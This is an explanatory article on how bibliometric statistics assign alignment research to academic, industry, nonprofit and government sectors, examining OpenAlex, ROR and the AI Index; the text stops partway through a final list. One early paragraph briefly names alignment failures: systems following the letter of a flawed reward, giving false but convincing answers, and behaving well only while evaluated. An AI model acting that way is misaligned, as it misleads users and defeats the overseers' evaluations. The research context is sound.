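# How bibliometric statistics classify nonprofit, government and independent alignment research

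## From an author's affiliation to a sector share

Bibliometrics is the statistical study of publications, including how many appear, who writes them and who cites them. One of its standard statistics is the sector share, such as "industry produces X% of research". A sector is a broad group of organisations, usually academia, industry, government or nonprofit. Analysts compute sector shares from the employers that authors name on their papers. This involves several decisions that can change the result substantially.

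Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers or users intend. It is part of AI safety, which also covers problems such as misuse. According to *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), one cause of misalignment is that developers train a system on a reward signal that usually fails to capture everything they meant, so the system follows the letter of its specification. Researchers look for ways to supervise systems that can produce false but convincing answers, study the inner workings of models, and test whether a model behaves well only while it is being evaluated.

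People use sector shares to make decisions. The US National Science Foundation has produced science indicators under congressional mandate since the 1950s. According to *Capturing Change in Science, Technology, and Innovation*, their uses include comparing sectors and looking for trends that may need policy attention. The intended readers of Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly statistical report, include policymakers and journalists, according to the United Nations University (UNU). Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, notes that industry's dominance of AI has led researchers in the field to call for stronger academic research. People use counts by subject in similar ways. In one paper, Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that 1-3% of AI publications concern safety, and ask companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety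 and ethical use.

### The five steps

Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) carried out the whole procedure for AI preprints (papers posted to a server before, or without, peer review) in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*. They documented it in enough detail for a reader to follow each decision.

The procedure starts with a corpus, the set of documents to count. Maganur and Kejriwal chose papers from 2021 through 2025 on arXiv, a preprint server that computer scientists use heavily.

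Next the analyst decides which papers are on the subject. Maganur and Kejriwal used arXiv's own category for artificial intelligence, which gave them 127,065 papers, 44,832 of them from 2025. Alignment has no arXiv category, so counting it requires a definition and, at this scale, an automated way to apply it. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), trained a classifier to find AI safety papers, using a definition that includes unwanted bias and explainability, according to ETO's *Documentation*. A 2026 forum post, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, used a language model to classify 55,794 papers from three leading machine learning conferences by title and abstract, and put fairness and explainability in separate classes outside safety. A paper on racial bias in a lending model could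 therefore count as safety research in ETO's data but not in the post's.

The next step uses the affiliation string, the text on a paper that gives an author's workplace. Maganur and Kejriwal looked each paper up in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, and used the web version of the preprint when OpenAlex did not have it. An affiliation string contains only what the authors chose to include. The byline of the paper by Bengio and colleagues lists universities and research institutes but no technology companies, so a count by byline would find no industry in that paper. Yet the declarations at the end list one author as chief technology officer of Mobileye and another as president of Oasis Labs, and a third had since joined Google DeepMind.

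The analyst must link each affiliation string to an organisation and give the organisation a type, such as education, company, nonprofit or government. OpenAlex and ETO both take their types from the Research Organization Registry (ROR), an open list of research organisations. Maganur and Kejriwal instead used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to sort the institutions on each paper into academic, industry and unknown. When the text was unclear, a second pass checked email domains. Addresses ending in .edu, .gov or .mil counted as academic and those ending in .com, .ai or .io as industry, while some .org addresses stayed unknown. The second pass raised accuracy from 87% to 93% on a sample of 100 papers, but this accuracy measures agreement with a scheme that has no nonprofit category. Email domains are also little help when an author uses a Gmail address, as the study's first author does.

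Last, the analyst groups the types into sectors and counts the papers in each. For 2025, Maganur and Kejriwal counted 18,335 academic-only papers, 2,594 industry-only papers, 7,441 mixed papers and 16,462 papers with unknown affiliations. Industry's share can correctly be reported as 5.8%, the share of all papers that are industry-only, or as 35.4%, the share of papers with known affiliations that have at least one company on them.

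### Counting rules

Suppose a paper has two authors, the first at a university and the second at a company. Three common rules treat it as follows.

- Whole counting gives every sector on the paper one full count: academia 1 + industry 1 = 2 counts from one paper.
- Fractional counting divides one count among the authors or organisations: academia ½ + industry ½ = 1.
- First-author counting gives everything to the first author's sector: academia 1 + industry 0 = 1.

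Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, call the whole-count rule "full counting" and split fractional counting into versions by author, address, organisation and country. These versions can give different sector shares. If the invented paper had a third author from the same university, academia would get ⅔ when the analyst divides credit by author but still ½ by organisation.

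These are only the familiar counting methods. *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (Gauffriau, 2020) identifies 32. Gauffriau also cites her earlier check of 99 bibliometric studies, in which the choice of method could affect the results of two thirds, and notes that many studies don't justify their choice. A single official series can also use more than one method. The National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators 2018* (2018) uses fractional counting in a chart of US academic and nonacademic articles. A later chart in the series, *U.S. business sector publications coauthored with academic, government, and foreign institutions*, uses whole counting, with a note that the sectors can add up to more than the total.

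Switching from whole to fractional counting affects small sectors most, because they share more of their papers. In 2006, 21.1% of academic publications had a coauthor in another US sector, compared with 64.7% of private nonprofit publications, according to the National Science Board's *Shares of U.S. sector publications coauthored with other U.S. sectors* (2018). The switch would therefore reduce universities' count slightly and nonprofits' count much more.

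### Why two sectors used to be enough

For most of science, splitting papers between academia and industry caused few problems, because universities wrote most papers and their share barely changed. Science & Engineering Indicators' *U.S. S&E articles, by field and sector* (2004) puts that share at 71.6% of US articles in 1988 and 73.6% in 2001. The National Science Board's *Share of U.S. S&E articles, by sector and field* (2018) attributes 307,413 of roughly 409,000 articles in 2016, or about 75%, to universities, 6% to industry and 5% to private nonprofits.

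Those nonprofits published mostly in medicine (63.1% of their articles) and biology (19.8%). Computer science made up 1.0%, or about 210 articles for the whole country, which was under 1% of US computer science articles that year. An analyst of computer science could have dropped those papers, or counted them as university papers, without noticeably changing the results.

The OECD's *Frascati Manual* (2015), the international guide to research and development statistics, groups performers of research into four sectors: business enterprise, higher education, government and private non-profit. The private non-profit sector includes only nonprofits that statisticians have not placed in one of the other three, so the manual states that a nonprofit can appear in any sector.

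Many studies of AI research use only two categories, academia and industry. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classifies every institution this way; four people looked up the 1,842 on which its automatic methods disagreed and chose one of the same two labels for each. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) finds an industry author on 27.65% of papers about language processing and treats the other 72.35% as purely academic. Houssard counts nonprofit researchers as academic, and *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) does the same with healthcare institutions. These groupings are reasonable for comparing companies with everyone else, but they mislead readers who take "academic" to mean "from a university".

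### Who produces alignment research

Universities and companies do much of the work in alignment research, as in other fields. In the conference data behind *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, Google DeepMind appears on 107 safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. But nonprofits, government bodies and independent researchers also produce alignment research, and the university and company categories were not designed for them.

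Nonprofit labs are research organisations outside universities and government that don't distribute profits to owners. Examples are METR, which measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, and Redwood Research. Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models or study their risks. *Affirmative safety* (2024) names the UK and US AI Safety Institutes among the bodies then starting to develop safety standards and evaluations. The UK institute has since been renamed the AI Security Institute.

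Independent researchers publish without naming an employer or university. A few authors do not give a legal name either. *Inverse scaling*, a 2023 paper on tasks on which larger language models do worse, lists The Floating Droid as an author, which leaves a database little to match.

Training programmes such as MATS and SPAR bring newer researchers together with experienced mentors. The forum post credits each safety paper to the one organisation that presumably led it, and MATS comes first with 48 papers, ahead of Mila, a Quebec AI institute, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. That result depends on the post's rule of crediting a programme even when its name appears only in the acknowledgements. Ordinary sector statistics are based on the byline, so they would count such a paper under whatever university or company the authors listed there.

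Only about 600 of roughly 2,300 safety papers have a confirmed link to any organisation, programme or funder on the post's list. That list includes the big company labs, so these producers' confirmed share is smaller still. Linked papers made up 5 of 9 in 2019 and 150 of 954 in 2026, so most of the recent growth comes from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations. However, the count leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which according to the post make up a large part of safety work, so major conferences are a poor guide to the remaining output. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the number of technical AI safety organisations grows by 24% a year and their staff by 21%.

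People move between sectors as well. *What holds AI safety together*, a study of coauthorship in 200 papers, finds that fewer than 10% of authors have several affiliations across the papers. Yet those authors make up over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness, a measure of how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others in the network. ETO sensibly credits each paper to the employer named on it, but this means that one person's research agenda can be counted under academia and then, after a change of job, under industry or the nonprofit sector.

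### Three ways a count can fail

A paper can be missing from the corpus, included without an affiliation, or included with an affiliation whose type is misleading. In an invented example to show the effects, universities wrote 60 of 100 alignment papers, companies wrote 20 and a nonprofit lab wrote 20, with no shared papers.

| What happens to the nonprofit lab's 20 papers | Academia | Industry | Nonprofit |
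|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst counts them correctly | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| They are missing from the corpus | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| They have no affiliation, and the chart leaves them out | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| The database types the lab as a company | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| The analyst groups the lab with academia | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Nobody can estimate from a dataset alone how many documents it is missing. ETO's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac, a public site of research statistics, says ETO has no way of knowing how much unpublished military and commercial research exists or how it would change the figures. A corpus of scholarly articles can also completely miss public work that researchers post only on a forum or a laboratory's blog.

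A missing affiliation produces the same shares in the table, but the papers without one can be counted. In the US figures for 2016, 6% of articles had no known sector. In Maganur and Kejriwal's preprints from 2025, 37% had none. The US figures draw on Scopus, a database of journals, books and conference proceedings, so the two are not strictly comparable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) leaves these papers out of its sector charts, which amounts to assuming that they divide among the sectors as the other papers do. ETO keeps them in the total for a field but may drop them from the sections on countries and organisations. An organisation without a ROR identifier keeps its name in ETO's data, but its type is null.

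Maganur and Kejriwal inspected 50 papers from the unknown group for each year by hand, and for 2025 they judged 62% to be academic and 30% mixed. They conclude that the unknown group mainly reflects poor metadata, not a different kind of author. That is plausible for universities and companies, although 50 papers is a small sample. The check can't show whether it is true of nonprofit labs, because every paper, including any from a nonprofit, had to be labelled academic, industry or mixed.

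A misleading organisation type is the hardest failure to catch, since the paper is included, the organisation is named and the shares add up to 100%. Houssard's rule would classify a nonprofit lab as academic. Maganur and Kejriwal's email rule could classify the same lab as unknown if its staff use .org addresses and as industry if they use .ai ones, and it would classify a US government institute with a .gov address as academic. Names can also mislead, as a keyword search for "corporation" might label the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit, as a company. If the error is in the ROR registry, anyone can request a change, and most requests take four to six weeks. A corrected record will not help if an analyst has decided to count nonprofits as academic.

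## OpenAlex: organisation types and missing affiliations

OpenAlex launched in January 2022 and now lists more than 500 million works. Anyone can use its data, and universities and research agencies have begun replacing commercial databases with it. OpenAlex assigns a type to every institution it recognises, so an analyst can roughly estimate each sector's share of papers with a few queries. Those queries count only papers that OpenAlex has linked to an institution, and the link is most likely to fail for organisations that are small, new or missing from ROR.

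### From affiliation string to institution type

OpenAlex's *Raw affiliation strings* describes the current method, which works roughly as follows.

1. OpenAlex collects the affiliation text for each author and stores it exactly as it arrived.
2. For each string, software finds about 18 candidate institutions.
3. A small model scores each candidate. The software then selects none, one or several of them, using ROR's information on which organisations belong to which.
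4. OpenAlex attaches the selected institutions to the author. Each institution brings its ROR details with it, including its country and type. If no institution fits but the address names a country, OpenAlex records the country alone.

An analyst can then search for all papers with at least one institution of a given type. A paper from a university and a company appears under both "education" and "company", so an analyst who adds up the results is using whole counting, even if unintentionally.

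OpenAlex introduced this method on 28 September 2026. It picks exactly the right institutions for 89% of strings in a random sample, up from 73% for the previous version. This average covers the whole database, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the method is for small research labs.

The old version relied on a model that OpenAlex last trained in April 2023, so it could not assign any institution that joined ROR after that date. To catch what the model missed, OpenAlex added a monthly pass of hand-written rules and a matching program from ROR. According to ROR (2025), running its program over 140 million strings produced new affiliations for 2.2 million works. The number of ROR organisations that appeared in OpenAlex rose from 93,000 to 100,600, which was still only about 90% of the active ones. Studies that used earlier copies of OpenAlex probably undercount organisations founded in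 the last few years, which matters for a young field.

### How an organisation gets into ROR

OpenAlex includes only institutions that have a ROR record. Justin Barrett, an engineer at OpenAlex, said in an interview with ROR (2023) that the team had "switched to completely ROR institutions" when it built the second version of its model. ROR's admission rules therefore determine which organisations OpenAlex can count.

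ROR's *Requesting registry updates* sets out those rules. An organisation must take part in research, and the main test is whether it appears as an affiliation, funder or publisher on research outputs. Before adding a new record, ROR's curators look for evidence that several people have named the organisation in several reputable research outlets. The organisation doesn't have to be a legal entity, but it should be collective, lasting and independent of any related organisation.

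Some things are usually out of scope:

- internal units of companies
- university departments
- funding programmes
- projects that are not organisations
- one-person organisations such as consultancies

These rules make sense for a registry meant to connect papers to organisations, but they have side effects for alignment research. A new lab has to publish before it qualifies, so its first papers may come out before the registry has an entry to match them to. A lab that publishes mainly on its own website may struggle to show that reputable outlets have named it. A company's safety team normally counts as part of the company, and an independent researcher can't qualify by creating a one-person institute.

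The registry is growing quickly, though. French (2026), in *ROR release 2.5, plus materials from recent events*, reports 124,882 records, including inactive and withdrawn ones, compared with 91,000 when ROR launched in 2019. Release 2.5 added 2,108 records.

### The eight types

OpenAlex's *Institution types* gives these definitions and examples.

| Type | What it covers | OpenAlex's examples |
|---|---|---|
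| Education | Universities, colleges and medical schools | Harvard, Oxford |
| Healthcare | Hospitals and medical centres, but not medical schools | Mass General, Johns Hopkins Medicine |
| Company | For-profit companies involved in research | Google, small biotech firms |
| Archive | Organisations that look after research and cultural heritage materials | Museums, libraries, zoos |
| Nonprofit | Non-governmental organisations that conduct or fund research | Max Planck Society |
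| Government | Government agencies that conduct or fund research | CNRS, US Geological Survey |
| Facility | Specialised research facilities | National laboratories, telescopes, particle accelerators |
| Other | Organisations that fit none of ROR's standard categories | University presses |

The Max Planck Society, the example for nonprofit, runs a large network of research institutes in Germany. CNRS, the example for government, is France's national research organisation. Both do basic research, mostly with public money. They have different types because CNRS is part of the French state, while the Max Planck Society is formally independent of the German state.

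In OpenAlex, the nonprofit category contains alignment organisations like METR and Redwood Research, but also every Max Planck scientist who publishes on machine learning. A rise in the nonprofit share of AI papers could therefore come from a few German institutes hiring more people. The government share has the same problem, since safety institutes are in the same category as CNRS. Anyone who wants to know about alignment nonprofits or safety institutes has to look them up by name.

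ROR has nine types, the eight above plus "funder", and ROR's *Data structure* allows an organisation to have several. According to ROR's *Schema 1.0*, the documentation for a format that ROR retired in December 2025, most organisations have just one type, which curators use their judgement to choose. Funders are the main exception, because ROR adds "funder" to every record with an identifier in a separate list of funders, usually alongside another type. ROR's example is the Deutsches Stiftungszentrum, a German foundation centre that is both a nonprofit and a funder.

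OpenAlex, by contrast, gives each institution exactly one type, and "funder" is not on its list. That omission settles most cases where ROR lists more than one type, but OpenAlex's definitions include no rule for the rest, such as an organisation that ROR lists as both a nonprofit and a facility. The type OpenAlex keeps determines the sector, and a user who sees only the result won't know that ROR listed another type.

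Bredahl (2025), in *openalexR*, a thread on OpenAlex's user forum, described a search for Canadian institutions that returned only 206 and left out most of the universities. She traced the problem to the type filter. OpenAlex had labelled many institutions as funders, and the "education" type had lost more institutions than most other types. One guess is that ROR lists multiple types in alphabetical order and a program kept only the last, which would turn "education, funder" into a funder but leave "funder, nonprofit" as a nonprofit. Whatever the cause, a sector chart made from that data could have understated academia's share even if no papers were missing.

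### Parent and child organisations

ROR also records how organisations relate to each other. A parent controls its child or contains it, as a university contains a research centre. "Related" organisations have a looser connection, such as shared resources. OpenAlex uses these links to build a lineage for each institution, which OpenAlex's *Institutions* defines as the institution and all its ancestors. A search for a university's lineage therefore also finds papers from its centres.

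Searches by lineage and by type can classify the same paper differently. Suppose an alignment centre has its own ROR record as a nonprofit, with a university as its parent, and an author names only the centre. The paper appears in the university's total because the university is in the centre's lineage, but it doesn't appear in a search for papers from education institutions because the matched institution is a nonprofit. If the centre had no ROR record of its own, OpenAlex could match the affiliation only to the university, and the paper would appear in both the university's total and the education search.

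Whether ROR lists an organisation as a "child" or as "related" can also affect which university's total includes its papers. Lovakov and Sterligov (2026), in *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications*, give the example of iDiv, a German biodiversity centre. Scopus could include iDiv's papers in a university's total, while OpenAlex treated the centre separately because ROR lists it as related. They also found the opposite problem with a physics research cluster that OpenAlex connects to universities in both Würzburg and Dresden. A paper that names the cluster and Dresden could count towards Würzburg's total even though none of its authors named Würzburg.

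### One string, three outcomes

In an invented example, a nonprofit's authors write "Fernhill Alignment Institute, Ashbridge, USA" on their papers. There is also an unrelated University of Ashbridge.

| Outcome | Institution in OpenAlex | Type | Country | Where a paper by its staff alone is counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct match | Fernhill Alignment Institute | Nonprofit | US | Nonprofit |
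| No match | None | None | US | Nowhere, or under "unknown" |
| False match | University of Ashbridge | Education | US | Academia |

For a correct match, the institute needs a ROR record and the software has to prefer it to the other candidates.

If the institute has no record, OpenAlex at best leaves the affiliation unmatched. It can still take the country from the address, so the paper may appear in a chart of countries but not in a chart of sectors. The effect is worse if the paper has a coauthor at a university. OpenAlex then lists one institution for the paper, of type education, and a joint project between a nonprofit and a university looks purely academic. Counting papers with unknown affiliations would not reveal this error, because the paper has a known affiliation.

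In the third case, the software assigns the institute's work to the university, perhaps because the two organisations share a place name and there is no better match. The work then counts towards academia's share.

An analyst can recover from all three, because OpenAlex keeps the original affiliation text and lets users search it. A search for "Fernhill Alignment Institute" would find the papers whatever the software did with them. This is the best way to count a small organisation's output in OpenAlex, and it fails only when authors write the name in an unexpected way or OpenAlex never received the text.

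### How common are false matches?

The best evidence on false matches comes from OpenAlex itself. Funders and universities increasingly use affiliation data to check whether applicants have links to organisations on government watch lists, so a false match can delay a grant. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* describes an attempt to remove false matches to these organisations. The team identified 192 listed organisations with ROR records, which together had about 4.24 million works. It then screened the roughly 2.5 million affiliation strings linked to them for unrelated organisations that the software had merged into a listed one because of a similar name. It found 6,191 and removed the links.

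Some of the errors involve similar names. The software linked a small US biotechnology firm to a Russian research institute with a nearly identical acronym. It also linked a division of a Japanese engineering company called "System Equipments" to a Chinese organisation whose name is roughly "System Equipment". The biotechnology firm had no ROR record, and OpenAlex says the other errors also occurred because the correct organisation had no record.

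In an example from the same post, OpenAlex linked papers from the University of Arizona's Optical Sciences Center to a company called Optical Sciences. The company has a ROR record, but the center does not. This error would change sector shares by crediting academic work to industry.

The 6,191 errors are about a quarter of one percent of the strings that OpenAlex checked. This is the share of a listed organisation's strings that belonged to someone else. For a small nonprofit, the relevant number is the share of its own strings that are assigned to another organisation, which can be far higher. The University of British Columbia, for example, has almost 200,000 distinct strings. If a neighbouring lab had only 50 strings and all of them were assigned to the university, the lab would lose 100% of its strings, while the university's error rate would be 0.025%.

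OpenAlex puts precision (the share of its links that are correct) above 98% and recall (the share of true links that it finds) above 90% for most academic institutions. It says errors can be especially acute for companies and small research institutes, which have few publications to train on and often have short names made of common words. Many alignment organisations fit that description.

### When the affiliation text is missing

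OpenAlex can't match an article to an institution when the affiliation text is missing. It gets much of its affiliation data from Crossref, where publishers register their articles, and some large publishers don't include affiliations there.

Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, measured the effect on 13,462,902 journal articles from 2018 to 2025. The articles came from journals included in agreements between a Swedish library consortium and 25 publishers, including the largest commercial ones. Jahn looked up the same articles in two copies of OpenAlex, one from September 2025 and one from after Walden, a rebuild of the whole database that OpenAlex released in November 2025. An article counted as covered if OpenAlex listed an institution for at least one author.

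| Copy of OpenAlex | Articles from 2023 with an institution | Articles from 2025 with an institution |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 95% | 61% |
| After the Walden rebuild | 84% | 54% |

Coverage fell for recent articles in both copies, and the rebuild separately lowered it for articles that OpenAlex had previously handled well. Across all years, 1,276,633 fewer articles had an institution after the rebuild.

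The original affiliation text disappeared along with the institutions, while the authors' names remained. This suggests that most of the loss happened before matching began. Differences between publishers also support this. Wiley gives affiliations to Crossref, and its coverage stayed stable. Elsevier does not, and after the rebuild only 6.3% of its articles from 2025 had an institution. Springer Nature doesn't either, but its results were mixed, so missing Crossref data can't be the full explanation. Jahn also suspects technical faults at OpenAlex.

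Missing affiliations can distort comparisons of sector shares over time. A chart that leaves out papers without an institution would include 84% of these articles for 2023 and 54% for 2025. The missing papers come disproportionately from one publisher, so the shares could change even if universities and companies published as before.

The counts also varied with the date of the search. Sterligov (2025), in *changing counts of papers linked to institutions?*, ran the same search three times for 2020 papers linked to the Technical University of Munich. The count for one journal was 14 in June 2025, 3 in early November and 14 again a few days later.

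Missing affiliations were a known problem before Walden. Lovakov and Sterligov cite a 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues, *Missing institutions in OpenAlex*, as one of several studies that found affiliation data less complete and less accurate than other parts of the database.

### What OpenAlex has repaired

Jahn's percentages describe two copies of the database from 2025, so they do not show its current coverage. When Jahn rechecked 500 of the affected Elsevier articles in mid-December, about a quarter already had affiliations. According to OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026), the team then restored 23.9 million affiliation strings missing from an internal table, which brought back institutions for about 20 million works. It also applied about 165,000 corrections collected through a tool from the French research ministry. The new matching software followed in September.

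Lovakov and Sterligov collected their data in October 2026, so their comparison with Scopus tests the repaired database. They started with 2,032 leading journals and kept the 639 for which OpenAlex and Scopus list nearly the same number of papers, so any remaining differences in institutions' counts should come mostly from affiliations. They then counted papers from 2020 to 2025 for the 200 German institutions with the most publications.

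OpenAlex had 6.8% fewer links between institutions and papers than Scopus. The gap was 4.9% for papers from 2020, 8.2% for 2024 and 6.6% for 2025. Before the update, OpenAlex's coverage had dropped noticeably for 2024, and the authors recommend redoing studies based on earlier copies of the database. The ranking of institutions by number of papers was almost identical in OpenAlex and Scopus, with a correlation of 0.993.

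They also examined 67 combinations of an institution and a journal where the two databases disagreed badly. These contained 4,645 links found only in Scopus. In 34% of them, OpenAlex had an entry for what was probably the same author but without that affiliation. In another 23%, it had no affiliation text for any author on the paper. There were only two cases where OpenAlex had the institution's name in the text but failed to assign it. Some checks against the published articles supported OpenAlex rather than Scopus.

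For large German institutions, matching now works very well, and missing text causes most of the problems. This may not hold for a nonprofit lab with a dozen papers, because all 200 institutions in the study publish a lot and the journals are among the most prestigious in their fields. Even within this group, one small institute, the Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology, had 159 papers in Scopus and none in OpenAlex.

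The results for computer science are mixed. The Association for Computing Machinery, a major publisher in the field, was one of only four publishers for which OpenAlex had slightly more links than Scopus. But OpenAlex listed just 91 papers from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, compared with 2,022 in Scopus. The study's selection rule excluded that journal, so the 6.8% figure doesn't reflect this gap.

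Small organisations also have fewer ways to fix errors. According to OpenAlex's *Affiliations*, member institutions can correct their own matches in bulk, and the changes go live within about two days. Membership that includes bulk editing costs $5,000 a year. Everyone else can report individual errors by filing a ticket. The data will therefore probably improve fastest for universities with library staff to maintain it. A small lab's cheapest option is to request a free ROR record and use the same name on every paper.

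### Affiliations on arXiv preprints

The studies above cover journal articles, but many alignment papers appear first, or only, on arXiv. It is hard to find out what affiliation data OpenAlex has for those papers.

OpenAlex lists Crossref, PubMed, publisher websites, ROR and the older Microsoft Academic Graph as the sources of its institution data, but not arXiv. Although the list may be incomplete, it suggests that OpenAlex gets affiliations for a preprint mainly when the paper also has a published version. Papers that their authors never submit to a journal or conference would then be the most likely to lack affiliations. Such papers may well come disproportionately from nonprofit labs and independent researchers, whose careers depend less on formal publications.

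OpenAlex could also get affiliations from PDFs, where authors print them. It has more than 60 million open-access PDFs and runs them through GROBID, a program that extracts structured information from papers. Lovakov and Sterligov point out that this could fill gaps in the affiliation data, but there is little sign that it has done so yet. When they repeated their analysis using only open-access journals, OpenAlex was 8.1% behind Scopus, slightly worse than the 6.8% for all journals. Missing PDFs are a further obstacle for arXiv papers, and OpenAlex included them in its list of bugs to fix in spring 2026.

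Maganur and Kejriwal found that 37% of arXiv AI papers from 2025 had unknown affiliations, which is the closest figure to a measure of completeness for preprints. Their figure reflects their whole procedure, so OpenAlex's own rate of missing affiliations could be higher or lower.

Someone could measure this without much difficulty by drawing a few hundred alignment preprints at random, reading the affiliations on the PDFs and comparing them with OpenAlex's records. It would be important to count missing text, failed matches and false matches separately, because new software can fix a bad match but missing text has to come from another source.

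## The AI Index: publications by sector

The AI Index has used OpenAlex for its publication figures since its 2025 edition, so gaps in OpenAlex's affiliation data affect those figures. The latest edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (April 2026), attributes 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 to academia. That percentage excludes every paper with an unknown affiliation, which may be around two fifths of the total.

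### How the AI Index counts papers

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), the first chapter of the AI Index, gives the publication figures and covers only English-language papers. The corpus starts with works that OpenAlex classifies as computer science, based on titles, abstracts, journal names and citations. This step would exclude an alignment paper that OpenAlex classifies as philosophy or law.

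Stanford HAI uses the CSO Classifier to find AI papers. The program processes each paper's title and abstract in three stages, matching the paper to a catalogue of about 15,000 computer science topics, of which 2,369 concern AI.

1. It looks for direct mentions of a topic.
2. It looks for related concepts, using word embeddings (lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together).
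3. It merges the results, removes outliers and adds the broader topics that each match belongs to.

This method finds about 258,000 AI papers from 2024, up from 102,000 in 2013. They make up 40.9% of all computer science publications in OpenAlex.

The corpus includes preprints. The chapter's chart of venues shows about 124,000 journal articles, 62,500 papers in repositories such as arXiv, and 62,000 conference papers for 2024. The text puts journals at 62.8% of the total, but in the chart they make up a little under half. A paper's year is the year of its latest version, so a preprint from 2023 that appears at a conference in 2024 counts towards 2024.

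The AI Index assigns papers to sectors by their authors' affiliations, and Stanford HAI notes in the appendix that one paper may count in several sectors. According to a footnote on countries, an affiliation can be stated in the paper or inferred from the author's most recent publications. If that also applies to sectors, a paper by a researcher who has left a university for a nonprofit lab could still count towards academia.

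The appendix doesn't give the date of the OpenAlex copy used for these figures, which matters because OpenAlex lost many affiliations in late 2025 and restored many of them in 2026.

### The 2024 shares

Worldwide, academia had 68.1%, government 12.4%, industry 11.5%, nonprofits 4.6% and other organisations 3.3%.

The chapter also has a chart of each sector's share in three regions. In the United States, academia had 50.9% and industry 24.5%, while government and nonprofits had between 11% and 14% each. In China, academia had 54.7%, government 25.1%, industry 18.0% and nonprofits 2.2%. In Europe, academia had 55.3%, and each of the other three sectors had between 10% and 18%.

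Nonprofits' share of publications was at least five times as large in the United States as in China. Some regional differences may come from the legal form of public research institutes such as CNRS and the Max Planck Society.

The regional figures are hard to reconcile with the global ones. Academia's share is below 56% in each of the three regions, which together account for about 59% of the credits with a known country. For the global figure to reach 68.1%, academia would need roughly 90% in the rest of the world, and industry could have at most about 4%. The rest of the world includes India, Japan, South Korea and Canada, so 4% looks too low for industry.

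The two charts probably count papers differently. The regional one has no "other" category, and an international paper may count toward all its sectors in every region where it has an author. The appendix doesn't explain the difference, so it is safer not to combine the two sets of figures.

### What the percentages measure

The five global shares add up to 100%, but shares of papers would add up to more than that if some papers count in several sectors. Stanford HAI most likely divides each sector's count by the sum of all five counts. If so, 68.1% is academia's share of that sum, and the share of papers with at least one academic author is higher.

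The chapter's figures on topics support this reading. According to the text, machine learning made up 37% of AI research in 2024, but the chart shows about 196,000 machine learning papers, which is 76% of the 258,000 AI papers. To get 37%, one has to divide by the sum of the chart's ten topic counts, about 529,000, which can include the same paper several times.

The gap can't be as large for sectors. If papers with a known affiliation average *m* sectors each, the share of them with an academic author is 68.1% × *m*. This share can't exceed 100%, so *m* is at most 1.47. Companies therefore appear on between 11.5% and 16.8% of these papers, and nonprofits on between 4.6% and 6.8%.

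### Papers with unknown affiliations

Stanford HAI excludes papers with unknown affiliations from both sector charts but keeps them in its chart of countries. The unknown share in that chart rose to 39.3% in 2024, a spike that Stanford HAI says probably reflects changes in metadata coverage. The unknown share is 37.3% in a similar chart by world region, perhaps because a paper can have a different number of region labels than country labels.

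If Stanford HAI also excluded the unknown group from its country chart, China's share of AI publications there would rise from 17.8% to 29.2%. The US share fell by 3 percentage points in 2024, and some of that drop could come from American papers moving into the unknown group.

The chapter doesn't give the share of papers with an unknown sector, but the share with an unknown country can be used instead. Let *s* be a sector's published share and *u* the unknown share.

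- If none of the unknown papers belong to the sector, its share of all papers is *s* × (1 − *u*).
- If all of them belong to it, its share is *s* × (1 − *u*) + *u*.

For academia, the lower limit is 68.1% × 60.75% = 41.4%. Adding the unknown 39.25% gives an upper limit of 80.6%.

| Sector | Published share | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 68.1% | 41% | 81% |
| Government | 12.4% | 8% | 47% |
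| Industry | 11.5% | 7% | 46% |
| Nonprofit | 4.6% | 3% | 42% |
| Other | 3.3% | 2% | 41% |

These are logical limits, not estimates. The upper limit for nonprofits assumes that all of the roughly 100,000 papers with missing data came from nonprofits, which is implausible. Only one sector can reach its upper limit, since each limit assigns all the unknown papers to that sector. The limits show how much of a published share depends on an assumption about these papers. The data don't prove that academia published more than industry, because industry's upper limit (46%) is higher than academia's lower limit (41%).

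Maganur and Kejriwal checked arXiv papers of unknown sector by hand and found that 62% were academic and 30% were mixed, which leaves 8% from industry. If the AI Index's unknown papers split the same way, academia's share would stay near 69%, but industry's would rise from 11.5% to nearly 20%.

That is probably too high for industry. Companies appeared on 35.4% of the papers with known affiliations that Maganur and Kejriwal studied, compared with at most 16.8% in the AI Index. Still, the missing data seems to have little effect on academia's published share, while industry's could be far from the true figure.

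### How multiple counting changes the limits

The limits above apply to credits. Suppose that of 100 papers, 42 are purely academic, 6 purely from industry, 12 joint and 40 unknown. Each joint paper gives a credit to both sectors, so academia gets 54 credits and industry 18, and a chart like Stanford HAI's would show 75% and 25%. The formula then gives academia a lower limit of 45%, even though 54 of the 100 papers are known to have an academic author.

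Papers of unknown sector can also belong to more than one sector. If all 40 in the example were joint papers between academia and industry, academia would appear on 94 papers and industry on 58. Both sectors would then be at their upper limits, so the rule that only one sector can reach its limit does not hold when counting by papers.

There are two further reasons to treat the limits as approximate:

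- **The unknown share may be too low.** More papers may have an unknown sector than an unknown country, because OpenAlex sometimes records only the country. That would make the true limits wider.
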